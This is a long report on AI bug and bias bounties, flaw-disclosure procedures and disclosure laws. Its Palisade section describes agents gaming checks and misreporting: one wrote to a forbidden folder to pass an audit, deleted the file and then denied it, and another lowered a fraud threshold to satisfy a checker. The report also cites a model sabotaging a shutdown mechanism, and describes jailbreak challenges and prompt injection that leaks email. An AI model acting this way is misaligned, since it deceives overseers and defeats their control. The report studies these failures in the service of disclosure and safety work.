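Anthropic has run similar bounties since 2024. The program described in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that gets a model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. The questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cybersecurity. Participants tested safeguards that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

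In one round, nearly 185 people spent about 3,000 hours over two months trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. None found a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic paid only for complete success, it received an average of 16 hours of unpaid testing from each participant. The failed attempts gave the company useful evidence that its safeguards worked.

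Anthropic then ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight levels, and passing each one required getting Claude to answer a question about such weapons. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first person to pass every level with one universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first to do so with several different jailbreaks. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model, and four teams won a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. That was $25,000 more than the two advertised prizes combined. One of the teams used a universal jailbreak.

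The public succeeded in a week, after invited testers had failed in two months. This is consistent with Maillart and colleagues' argument for a large and changing crowd of testers, but the two groups had different tasks. The public had to get eight answers instead of ten, and could win money without finding a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic nevertheless went back to inviting participants. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 and explained that limiting entry let the company give participants timely feedback. Anthropic updated the page when the round closed that May but gave no results. By 2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to the forum essay, and entry still required relevant experience and a non-disclosure agreement.

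Anthropic's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company has opened a separate HackerOne programme for those that defeat the cybersecurity safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. It gave no reward amounts when it announced the programme.

### Google's AI programme

Google added AI to its abuse bounty in 2023 and launched a separate public programme for it in October 2025. The reward depends on both the product and the harm. Reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data can earn $20,000 in flagship products, such as the Gemini apps and the AI features in Search, and $15,000 in standard products, such as AI Studio. The maximum for leaks of sensitive data is $15,000 in either type of product, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches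 AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

Google also pays for reports of attacks that persistently stop an AI service from working or that steal a model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it works.

Google's bounty programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, but it will pay for some of the effects of prompt injections. If hidden text makes Gemini send the user's email to a stranger, that should count as a data leak, but Google pays nothing if the text only makes Gemini insult the user.

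People can report content problems through a feature in each AI product, but they aren't paid for doing so. Google said it didn't think a reward programme was "the right format for addressing content-related issues", because the programme's main purpose was to encourage reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse.

Google publishes more about its results than OpenAI does. According to MediaPost, Google received about 150 reports of AI bugs in 2024 and paid $55,000 for them, and one in six led to an important improvement. In 2025 it paid more than $890,000, about 16 times as much, but this was only about 5% of the $17.1 million Google paid through all its bounties, based on figures in SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*.

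Google paid nearly half of the $890,000 at one invitation-only event in Tokyo that April. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that participants filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 a report. The average in 2024 was under $400, although the 150 reports that year may include invalid ones. The new programme accounted for another $390,000 by the end of 2025, according to heise online's news article *Google*. These totals show that Google will spend heavily on AI flaws within its scope, but not how many people sent reports about content or what Google did with those reports.

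### A bounty for misalignment

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, paid for evidence of misalignment that arose without an attacker. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group received 295 submissions between 5 August and 9 September 2025 and paid for nine. One earned $1,000, three earned $500 each and five earned $250 each, a total of $3,750.

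Palisade wanted examples of misbehaviour that occurred "without contrived prompts or deliberate abuse". Each example also had to be new, plausible, harmful and simple enough to explain in two or three sentences. Palisade also looked for "viral potential", because it wanted to raise public awareness of AI risks. That criterion favours striking stories over dull but common failures, so Palisade didn't select examples by public harm alone either.

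Entrants submitted a prompt and a container, a self-contained software environment that other people can run. Palisade ran each submission itself with an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model, so it didn't have to trust submitted transcripts. A language model screened the records of the agent's actions, and people then reviewed all the examples and chose the winners.

One winning entry closely resembles case (e), in which a model misreports its work. The agent had to combine log files and pass an automated audit. Its instructions strictly forbade writing to a certain shared folder, but most of the audit's points were for having a file there. The agent created the file, got the maximum score and then deleted the file. When asked how it had done the task, it left this out and said it had taken care to avoid the folder.

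In another entry, a checking program rejected the agent's financial audit because the audit had flagged too few anomalies. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious transaction from 10,000 to 1,000 and changed the report's total from zero to five. The total of zero was wrong because of a software bug. The agent later fixed the bug but never restored the original threshold. When asked to describe its steps, the agent replied that it couldn't share them.

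These examples show what an agent can do, but not how often users encounter such behaviour. Entrants could keep changing a scenario until the agent misbehaved, and some winning prompts nudged it. In the log-file case, the agent read that a failing score would lead to its decommissioning. Turtayev and colleagues didn't test whether it would have acted differently without that threat, but they published the submissions so that others could test this.

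No company programme described above clearly pays for misalignment that occurs without an attacker. Google explicitly excludes alignment issues, and Anthropic's public bounty excludes problems with the model's responses. OpenAI's rule on harmful agent actions comes closest, but it requires that an attacker could abuse the flaw, so a tester would have to persuade OpenAI to waive that requirement or read it broadly.

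### The programmes and the five test cases

The last column of the table assumes that each failure occurred in a product the programme covers.

| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can enter | Published results | Test cases it might pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacking, harmful agent actions, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public | Six rewards by the latest count; no number of submissions | (a), perhaps (b) |
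| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks of biological safeguards | $50,000 | Approved applicants | None | None |
| Anthropic private jailbreak bounties | Universal jailbreaks, mainly concerning weapons | $15,000 in 2024, $35,000 in 2026 | Invited researchers and approved applicants | One round: nearly 185 participants and no universal jailbreak | None |
| Anthropic public challenge, 2025 | Jailbreaks that passed all eight levels | $20,000 | Public | 339 participants; four teams won $55,000 | None |
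| Anthropic cybersecurity jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | None stated | Security researchers | None at launch | None |
| Anthropic public bounty | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | None stated in the policy | Public | None in the policy | Perhaps (a) |
| Google AI programme | Attacks on accounts, data, models and services | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Public | $390,000 paid by the end of 2025 | (a) |
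| Palisade Misalignment Bounty, 2025 | Agent misbehaviour without an attacker | $1,000 | Public | 295 submissions; nine won $3,750 | (e), perhaps (b) |

**(a) Hidden text makes an agent leak a user's email.** Google could pay up to $15,000 for this in a flagship or standard product. OpenAI's safety programme could pay up to $7,500 if the attack works at least half the time. Anthropic's public bounty doesn't mention prompt injection, so the outcome may depend on whether its staff blame the product's code or the model's response. Palisade would have rejected the report, because an attacker deliberately caused the leak.

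**(b) An agent deletes a user's data.** The harm is material, but OpenAI could reject a report of an accidental deletion because no attacker is involved or because the tester can't reproduce it consistently. If she shows that a malicious web page can trigger the deletion, both OpenAI and Google would probably accept the report. Google could then pay up to $20,000 if the agent is in a flagship product, though an accidental deletion would probably earn her nothing.

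Anthropic would probably not pay for an accidental deletion. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that edits files without asking each time, and Anthropic considers the user who turns it on responsible for the agent's ability to change files in the working folder. Palisade might have paid for a deletion that recurred in a container, if it differed enough from well-known cases such as Jason Lemkin's.

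**(c) A chatbot reinforces a delusion.** All three companies would probably refuse to pay. A tester could try OpenAI's case-by-case route by proposing a specific remedy, such as a warning after many hours of conversation, but OpenAI could reply that this was a general product improvement. The failure doesn't suit Palisade's format either, because the winning agents performed short computer tasks, whereas a delusion involves a real person and can take weeks to develop (Allan Brooks's took three).

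**(d) A model ranks CVs differently by name.** None of these programmes clearly covers bias. OpenAI's case-by-case rule requires harm to users, but here the user is the recruiter and the person harmed is the applicant. Palisade was looking for agents with unintended goals, and a model can produce a skewed ranking without having such a goal. Payment for this kind of evidence has come mostly from occasional bias bounties.

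**(e) A model misreports its work.** Anthropic's public bounty and Google's programme both exclude hallucinations. OpenAI would require material harm, which is hard to show if a model falsely claims to have run code. Palisade paid for at least two examples of agents that left important actions out of their reports of what they had done.

The novelist's finding doesn't fit any of these programmes well either, since it involves no hijacked agent, stolen data or answers to weapons questions. She could report it without being paid.

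### Why companies keep the scope narrow

The companies' explanations and rules suggest that they want reports they can verify, fix and price.

Some flaws are hard to verify. A reviewer can confirm that an attack leaks a passcode by repeating it on a test account, but deciding whether a conversation encouraged a delusion takes judgement, and two reviewers may disagree.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties show that a company can make some model behaviour easier to verify by writing a test in advance. Each company chooses a set of forbidden questions and pays for a jailbreak that gets them answered. A company could do something similar for biased hiring by publishing rules for constructing pairs of CVs and stating how large a difference in ranking would earn a reward. This would be harder for users' delusions, because the harm depends so much on the person. Any fixed test also encourages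 people to ignore failures that it doesn't measure.

OpenAI's requirement that a flaw have a discrete fix is reasonable for a programme meant to pay for repairs, but the company doesn't apply it consistently across its bounties. It pays up to $50,000 for a jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards, even though engineers often can't remove a jailbreak completely. OpenAI evidently wants to know about some dangers even if it can't eliminate them.

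A company can also respond to a report by warning users. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. If companies offered a similar reward for flaws that involve no attacker, they would at least pay someone who showed that users needed a warning about a model's false accounts of its work.

A company can price bounties most easily when it can rank harms in a table, as Google does. Anthropic has drafted a comparable scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily attackers can find the jailbreak. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that helped a model discover the Log4Shell software vulnerability in December 2021 would have been severe, but one that helps a model find it today would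 score zero because every scanner already detects it.

The scale shows that a company can grade model behaviour. But all four scores measure help to an attacker, and grading stops if the first score is zero. A report that a chatbot persuaded a user to stop taking prescribed medicine would therefore get the lowest rating, however ill the user became. To pay for such findings, a company would need another scale, perhaps based on how badly the failure hurts people and how many it affects.

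A narrow scope also limits the number of reports staff must read. Given curl's flood of weak reports, limiting the volume is a good reason to restrict who may enter or to require a reproducible demonstration, but a weaker reason to exclude whole kinds of harm. Palisade accepted reports of misalignment from the public and sorted them using containers and automatic screening, although it had only 295 to sort.

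### Whether scope follows the company's losses

A critic could object that the companies pay for flaws that cost them money and neglect those that hurt the public, and several rules support this. OpenAI pays people who get a model to reveal proprietary information about its reasoning, and Google pays for reports of ways to steal model parameters. OpenAI's rules also treat a way to evade a ban as a reportable flaw. If Midjourney had adopted the same rules, it might have paid Reid Southen for explaining how he got back into its service after being suspended, but probably not for showing that its images plagiarised other people's work.

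However, the biggest rewards for AI flaws in the table, OpenAI's $50,000 and Anthropic's $35,000, are for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, whose victims would mostly be members of the public. An agent that leaks email also hurts its user before it hurts the company. Even ban evasion can harm the public, because the person returning may be a fraudster.

These failures would also hurt companies, through lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity, so their interests are hard to separate from the public's. Anthropic's jailbreak bounties also help it test whether its models meet its own safety standard for release. The objection therefore holds for some categories but doesn't explain the largest rewards.

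Whether someone can exploit the flaw explains the pattern better. The companies pay when an attacker could steal data, take over an agent, abuse an account or get help with a weapon. They mostly don't pay when a product harms people through ordinary use, even if the harm is severe. Their criteria resemble the older definition of a vulnerability, with a few kinds of catastrophic misuse added. They also don't pay for some exploitable flaws, including most jailbreaks.

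Premise 4 therefore holds for conventional attacks and the most serious kinds of misuse, but it is much weaker for delusions, bias and false accounts of work. Anthropic and Google invite unpaid reports about model behaviour, although skilled testers tend to choose the work that pays best.

The forum essay proposes changes including publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, lowering the barriers to private programmes and paying for reports of harmful scheming by models. It also suggests that companies study whether their safety bounties are useful. Published examples would be the cheapest change, and would help most with OpenAI's case-by-case rule, because testers currently have to guess how it applies.

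Independent organisations can pay for reports of flaws that the companies' bounties leave out. Palisade's total of $3,750 was tiny compared with the $890,000 that Google paid for AI flaws in 2025, but a foundation or public body could fund a larger programme and choose its scope according to public harm. The funder would still need the developer's cooperation to repair the model. It also couldn't waive the developer's terms of service, so a tester who won a bounty might still lose her account.

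## How reports of unsafe behaviour are checked, graded and passed on

The first half of premise 5 is that reports made on company terms reach the people who can fix the flaw. This requires someone to accept the report, confirm the behaviour, judge its severity, choose a remedy and tell other companies whose products may share the problem. Software security has routines for these steps, but they mostly rely on the recipient being able to run an exploit and see whether it works.

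In case (d), a model ranks CVs differently depending on the applicant's name, without any exploit. Suppose a small firm sells employers a recruitment tool that uses a large developer's model, and a tester who notices the bias wants both companies to know.

### Getting the report accepted

Some firms have no channel for receiving reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that 36% of AI vendors had no disclosure channel. Discrimination, toxicity, misinformation and similar content problems made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents, yet only 5% of vendors accepted them as vulnerability reports. The paper recommends that vendors at least track these problems through a separate reporting channel, but not that they treat them as vulnerabilities. A separate channel would suit a tester if the people reading the reports could get the product changed.

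When a company has separate reporting channels, a valid report can go to the wrong one. In 2021 Twitter ran a contest for finding bias, described below, on the same platform as its security bounty. It warned in *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) that it would close bias reports as "Not Applicable" if they were sent to the security bounty.

The model's developer may also need details that the tester doesn't have. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, because laws differ by location. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but not for these other details. Someone testing a recruitment tool may not even know which model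 it uses.

### Why one transcript proves little

Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of runs, and a reviewer repeats the tester's prompt 50 times. The chance that all 50 runs are harmless is 0.98^50, or about 36%. In that case, the reviewer might reject an accurate report.

In general, if a behaviour appears in a share *p* of runs, *n* independent runs miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

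| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance that 50 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected cases in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 | 1,000 |

A transcript of a failure shows that the model can fail, but not whether the tester needed one attempt or a thousand. Turtayev and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. At that rate, someone who ran the test ten times would have had a 48% chance of seeing no sabotage.

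A single run is not evidence of biased ranking, because one of two CVs that differ only in the name has to come first. The tester needs many pairs. If one group of names wins 28 of 50 pairs, the company can reasonably dismiss the result, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven nearly half the time. If the group wins 560 of 1,000, the proportion is still 56%, but a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven less than once in 5,000 attempts.

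She should also swap the order of the CVs, because the model may prefer whichever one it reads first. She should vary the names and jobs too, because results from only two names may not apply to others.

Case (c), in which a chatbot reinforces a delusion, is much harder to reproduce. Nobody can ethically repeat a three-week conversation with 149 vulnerable people. A tester could have another model play the user, but the company might object that real people behave differently. If the user agrees, the company could instead look up the original conversation, and several developers asked Longpre and colleagues for a better way to identify sessions in reports. The log would confirm one case. An estimate of how many more there are would settle the dispute, but only the company can search its other logs to make one.

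### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure as a procedure for arguments of this kind. It starts with the model card, in which the developer states the model's intent and scope. The recruitment firm's card might include a promise that neither group of names will win more than 52% of matched pairs.

The tester submits inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. She explains which promise the outputs break and whether the error looks like a one-off or a pattern. The developer checks that her examples support her claim, then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and contradicts the stated intent. If her data are incomplete or skewed, the developer can ask for more or reject the report on statistical grounds.

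The tester can appeal any rejection to an independent panel. If the firm replies that its own records show no bias, the panel can ask for those records, read them in confidence if they are too sensitive to show her, and decide whether they rebut her evidence. Cattell and colleagues expect developers and testers to settle most reports without the panel.

The appeal matters more here than in software security. If a company rejects a software exploit, the finder can publish it and let other people try it. Someone with statistical evidence of bias can publish too, but Cattell and colleagues point out that outsiders may be unable to tell a fair sample from a skewed one. A bounty agreement may also forbid publishing a rejected report.

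The panel could also consider a common use that the card doesn't mention. It might recommend adding the use to the card, suggest temporary safeguards or decide that the problem should be made public even though it is out of scope.

All of this depends on developers choosing to take part. Cattell and colleagues suggest that expert panels planned for AI audits could hear the appeals, but a developer can decline to have an outside judge.

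### The OLMo exercise

The DEF CON exercise on OLMo tried out this procedure with 495 participants and 200 reports. It also covered WildGuard, a separate model meant to filter out harmful requests and answers. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund, according to McGregor and colleagues.

The judges asked whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show the judges only the failures. Even so, spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

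Many participants expected a single successful attack to count, as it would in software security. One security engineer kept submitting individual jailbreaks and grew frustrated when the judges rejected them. The judges then introduced two payments, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. This kept people interested, but participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them.

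After several conversations with the judges, the engineer learned to demonstrate general failures. He won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. In total he earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. A company could do the same for reports of biased rankings, paying a little for a promising first result and more for the full measurement, as long as it limited the number of small awards.

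Participants could report any departure from the documentation, but they mostly tried to get past the safeguards. McGregor and colleagues attribute this focus to the conference's audience. Opening a programme to all kinds of flaw may therefore do little to change what is reported if the participants are all hackers.

The judges also found harm hard to assess. Some answers were dangerous only if the person asking had bad intentions, and others were illegal or taboo only in some countries. McGregor and colleagues advise any organisation that can't judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting that use. On that advice, a firm selling a recruitment tool should have someone who understands discrimination.

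McGregor and colleagues think the most powerful improvement the organisers could make is to let participants label outputs as safe or unsafe themselves. They also recommend publishing successful reports as examples and tracking testers' past accuracy. At the conference, staff made up for poor instructions by effectively running a help desk, which would be hard to do in an online programme.

The exercise is weaker evidence about appeals. Volunteers took the participants' side in discussions, but the judges came from the Allen Institute, which made OLMo, and from its partner, the UL Research Institutes. A commercial developer with more to lose might also have been less generous.

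### Bias bounties and the grading of harm

A bias bounty pays people to find unfair treatment in an AI system, whether or not an attacker causes it. Twitter ran the first one. Ten months before it opened, a PhD student named Colin Madland tweeted that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm favoured his face over a Black colleague's, and other users began running their own tests, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). Twitter's researchers then confirmed that the algorithm didn't treat everyone equally.

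For one week in the summer of 2021, Twitter gave participants the model and its code and offered five prizes, totalling $7,000, for finding further harms. The $3,500 first prize went to a demonstration that the algorithm favoured slimmer people and lighter skin. Other winners showed that it tended to crop out elderly and disabled people and favoured Latin script over Arabic, according to DesignTAXI's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People*.

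*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes how judges graded the entries in Twitter's bias bounty. Each kind of harm had a base score, which the judges multiplied according to how severe the damage was, how many people it affected, how likely it was and how well the entrant had demonstrated it. Unintentional harms earned more points than those that needed a doctored image. Under Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, by contrast, a flaw gets no score unless it helps an attacker. Twitter's rubric shows that a company can also rank harms that involve no attacker.

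The multiplier for the number of people affected gave a bias against a small group a lower score than an equally severe bias against a larger one, which discouraged people from looking for biases against small groups. Kucenko and colleagues report this criticism from the Algorithmic Justice League, which gave trans people as an example. The League also complained that Twitter hadn't published the winners' scores, so nobody could see how the rubric worked in practice, and that those who first raised the problem got no recognition or reward.

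The experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted raised a similar problem with single severity scores. Flattery or slightly misleading information may do little harm in any one conversation but a lot across millions of them. Longpre and colleagues' reporting form, FLARE-AI, therefore asks for separate ratings of harm to individuals and harm to society. A delusion would rate high for individual harm even if it were rare. A biased ranking might move one applicant down a single place on a list, but the same small bias across many employers could keep thousands of people from getting interviews.

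In January 2024 the US Defense Department opened a bias bounty, which MilitarySpot's *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024) described as the first of two. Members of the American public tested an open-source language model through a chat window, and didn't need to know how to code. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the top prize of $9,000 from a fund of $24,000. Among other biases, he found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men. Kucenko and colleagues found no record of the second bounty.

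The department later organised a test for unsafe medical advice. Participants tested language models for summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions, and found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025). More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, and the department expected to turn the results into benchmarks for evaluating future suppliers (CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025)). The total doesn't show how many of the findings were real problems, though the participants included people who could recognise bad medical advice.

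These contests show that people will look for harms that arise without an attacker if someone pays them, and that they find some the developer missed, but not that companies want to pay for this. Kucenko and colleagues searched material published up to November 2024 and found five bias bounty programmes. Twitter's was the only one in which a company tested its own AI tool, and Twitter never repeated it. The cropping algorithm was also a fairly safe choice, because users had already exposed its bias and Twitter had partly retired it.

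The contests also did little to reach the people whom biased systems hurt. Four of the five programmes were open to the public, but most winners had technical backgrounds. A job applicant may be the first to notice that a recruitment tool is treating her unfairly, but she would have trouble competing with a machine-learning engineer.

### What replaces a patch

Twitter dealt with its cropping problem mainly by cropping less. In a post republished by Predictive Analytics World, the company explained that it had begun showing standard-sized photos in full on its mobile timeline because it believed people should decide how to crop their own pictures. The model then had many fewer photos to crop, but the change didn't make it fair.

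The OLMo reports led to other remedies, including a change to the documentation after the legal-advice finding. Other reports revealed that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer itself, and users could still persuade OLMo to answer. A stricter connection would fix that without retraining either model, though McGregor and colleagues also expected the reports to improve later versions of both.

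The recruitment firm has similar choices:

- It can ask the developer to retrain the model, which may take months and is outside the firm's control.
- It can remove names before the model reads the CVs.
- It can stop ranking applicants and use the model only to summarise their experience.
- It can warn employers about the bias.

Removing names from CVs takes little work and is easy to test, but other details can reveal the same information. Amazon, for example, abandoned a recruiting tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing terms associated with women. Warning employers is quicker still, but it helps applicants only if employers read the warning and change what they do.

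Kucenko and colleagues describe a more ambitious scheme, by Globus-Harris and colleagues, which pays for the flaw and the remedy together. A participant identifies a group for which a model performs badly and submits another model that does better for that group. The organiser tests both models on data the participant hasn't seen. If the new model does better for the group, an algorithm combines it with the old one, which lowers errors for the group and overall. The reward can depend on the size of the group and of the improvement. In a small trial with 83 students in 36 teams, those who combined their own analysis with automated methods did better than those who relied on algorithms alone.

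This works best when everyone agrees on the right answer. In recruitment, the "right" answers often come from an employer's past decisions, which may have been biased. A new model could match those decisions more closely without treating applicants any better. The scheme also can't correct for data that leave out part of the population.

The company has to check that any remedy worked. Cattell and colleagues propose keeping the evidence from each accepted report and rerunning it periodically, because a flaw can return in a later version. They also propose adding reported examples to the developer's training and test data. The developer should keep the two sets apart, because a model trained on the reported examples may pass a test that uses them and still fail on new ones.

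Checking a fix takes as much testing as checking the original flaw. To be 95% confident that a harmful behaviour now occurs in less than 0.5% of runs, a company needs about 600 runs with no failures. If the repaired recruitment tool prefers one group of names in 510 of 1,000 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 54%. The company should decide before testing what result would show that the fix worked, or it could claim success after almost any improvement.

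A fix must also be checked for side effects. For instance, a chatbot trained to stop encouraging delusions might start dismissing users' accurate suspicions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends tracking each finding, ranking it by risk and verifying that the remedy hasn't caused new problems. It warns that testing without those steps is "merely a performative exercise".

### Telling other companies

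Even if the firm removes names from its own tool, other products may use the same model for recruitment. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* recommends that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to its provider or tell testers which model they use and where to report flaws in it. The provider would then have to warn its other customers, and perhaps competitors whose models behave similarly.

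There is little sign that developers warn competitors, although eight of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared had some process for coordinating with other organisations. The systems also categorised flaws differently from one another, so a tester couldn't easily reuse a report written for one system in another.

She could try a public catalogue or a coordination centre instead. The table shows what several of them accepted when Longpre and colleagues examined their forms in 2025.

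| Recipient | What it accepts | Fields, required and total | Would it take a biased ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | 13 of 23–29 | Probably not |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 18–20 of 28–45 | Probably not |
| MITRE ATLAS | AI incidents, with a focus on attacks | 15 of 53 | Perhaps, once it has harmed someone |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards, including ethical problems | 6 of 13–19 | Yes |
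| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, drawn from news reports | 7 of 19 | Yes, if the press has covered it |
| AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI controversies | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 9 of 10 | Yes |

The organisations with the most experience of getting companies to fix flaws mostly want reports of security problems, while those that accept reports of bias mainly record them. The CVE Program accepts flaws in AI products, but only if they meet its definition of a vulnerability.

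Coordination centres can be more flexible than catalogues. In 2019 researchers found a way past the machine-learning model in Cylance's antivirus software. The CERT Coordination Center published a note about the flaw, although it never received a CVE identifier, according to Cattell and colleagues. But that case involved an attacker, so it doesn't show that the centre would take up a complaint about CVs.

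### One form for many recipients

FLARE-AI is meant to spare testers from filling in all these forms. Its 49 expert advisers came from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the CERT Coordination Center and several incident databases. Those who report flaws asked for a short form, while those who receive reports asked for more detail. The resulting form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows only those relevant to the case.

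The form begins with three yes-or-no questions. If our tester answers no to the questions about past harm and malicious use, the form classifies the biased ranking as a hazard. If an employer has already rejected people because of the ranking, the form classifies it as a real-world incident. It classifies reports that involve malicious use as security incidents if harm has occurred and as vulnerabilities if it hasn't.

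If the flaw involves sexual images of children, real or synthetic, the form blocks the normal submission and directs the tester to the proper authorities. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this, although Google's programme sends people to a separate form for illegal content.

The tester then describes the flaw and identifies the system, or marks it as unknown. The form suggests policies the behaviour may have broken and organisations that may want to hear about it. She can download the report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. The report uses a standard format that their software can read and sort. She might send the report on the biased ranking to the recruitment firm, the model's developer and AVID.

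This should save her hours, particularly if several companies' models share the flaw. It is not yet known whether the form leads to more reports. Longpre and colleagues left that question, and the form's effect on the speed of triage, to future research. In their early trials, security researchers used the form to report flaws they had already found. The trials helped to remove confusing terms, but they couldn't show whether an ordinary job applicant would find the form or complete it.

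A form that makes good reports easier to send also makes bad ones easier to send. Companies were already struggling to handle large numbers of AI-written reports, and FLARE-AI lets someone send the same weak report to dozens of organisations at once. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues about near-duplicate reports with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Grouping would reduce the reading, but someone would still have to run the test on the 1,000 pairs of CVs. The form can send the tester's evidence to the firm and the developer on the same day, but neither has to run the test or reply to her.

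## Laws that oblige companies to receive and act on reports

Legislators have options between relying on company promises and creating a free-standing right to test. They can require an organisation to publish a disclosure policy, promise not to sue testers, repair the flaws testers find or report those flaws to a regulator. In 2020 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to publish policies that include a promise not to sue, and the results are the closest thing to an experiment with a compulsory safe harbour.

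### The order to American agencies

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01 on 2 September 2020. It required civilian executive-branch agencies to publish a disclosure policy for their internet-accessible systems and maintain a process for handling reports (CISA, 2020). Agencies had 180 days to comply, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each policy had to authorise good-faith research and promise not to "recommend or pursue legal action" over it. Each agency decided for itself whether a tester had acted in good faith, which is also a weakness of Anthropic's and GitHub's safe harbours.

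The other terms are generous compared with those of commercial bounties. Under CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, agencies must accept anonymous reports, and they promise to acknowledge a report within three business days if the tester leaves contact details. Testers must give the agency "a reasonable amount of time" to fix the problem, but they don't need its permission to publish.

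The template also warns agencies not to authorise tests of a supplier's service unless the supplier agrees. If an agency's website offered a chatbot built on a commercial model, a tester might have permission to probe the website but not the model.

In July 2021 CISA opened a shared platform where agencies could receive reports after Bugcrowd staff had checked each one. The table combines figures up to December 2022 from CISA's *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023) with 2023 figures from a news article, Greig's *CISA*.

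| | July 2021 to December 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency programmes | 40 | 51 |
| Reports | 4,091 | 7,058 |
| Valid reports | 1,330 (33%) | 1,094 (16%) |
| Flaws fixed | 1,119 | 872 |

In the first period, agencies took an average of 38 days to fix a flaw, much less than the usual 90-day wait before publication. In 2023, there were about 2.6 times as many reports per month as before, but the number of valid ones had risen by less than a quarter.

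These figures don't show what the legal promise achieved. The directive applied to civilian agencies at the same time, so there is no similar group without it to compare them with. Many agencies had no formal way to receive reports before 2020, so there is no good baseline. The directive also made agencies widen the scope of their policies until they covered every internet-accessible system after two years, so some of the growth in reports may be due to testers having more to test.

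CISA compared agencies before and after they joined the platform. On average, an agency received three reports in the quarter before joining and 70 in the quarter after, and its valid reports rose from one to 16. The deadline for publishing a policy had passed four months before the platform opened, so most of these agencies should already have promised not to sue. The Labor Department said its policy "hardly received any" attention from researchers until the department joined.

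That suggests a promise does little if testers don't know about it or don't think anyone will read their reports. But agencies chose whether to join, and those that did may have been more ready to deal with reports.

Some of the increase was probably temporary. If each of the 40 programmes received 70 reports in its first quarter, that would account for about 2,800 of the 4,091 reports in the first period. Maillart and colleagues found a similar early peak in commercial bounties.

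### Paid and unpaid reports to the government

The directive doesn't require agencies to pay for reports, and the template suggests asking testers to waive any claim to payment. But the Department of Homeland Security used the platform to run a bounty called Hack DHS. It invited 726 researchers to test 13 systems and paid $329,900 for 235 vulnerabilities, or about $1,400 each. CISA classed 17% of them (40) as critical, compared with 14% (192) of all valid reports on the platform.

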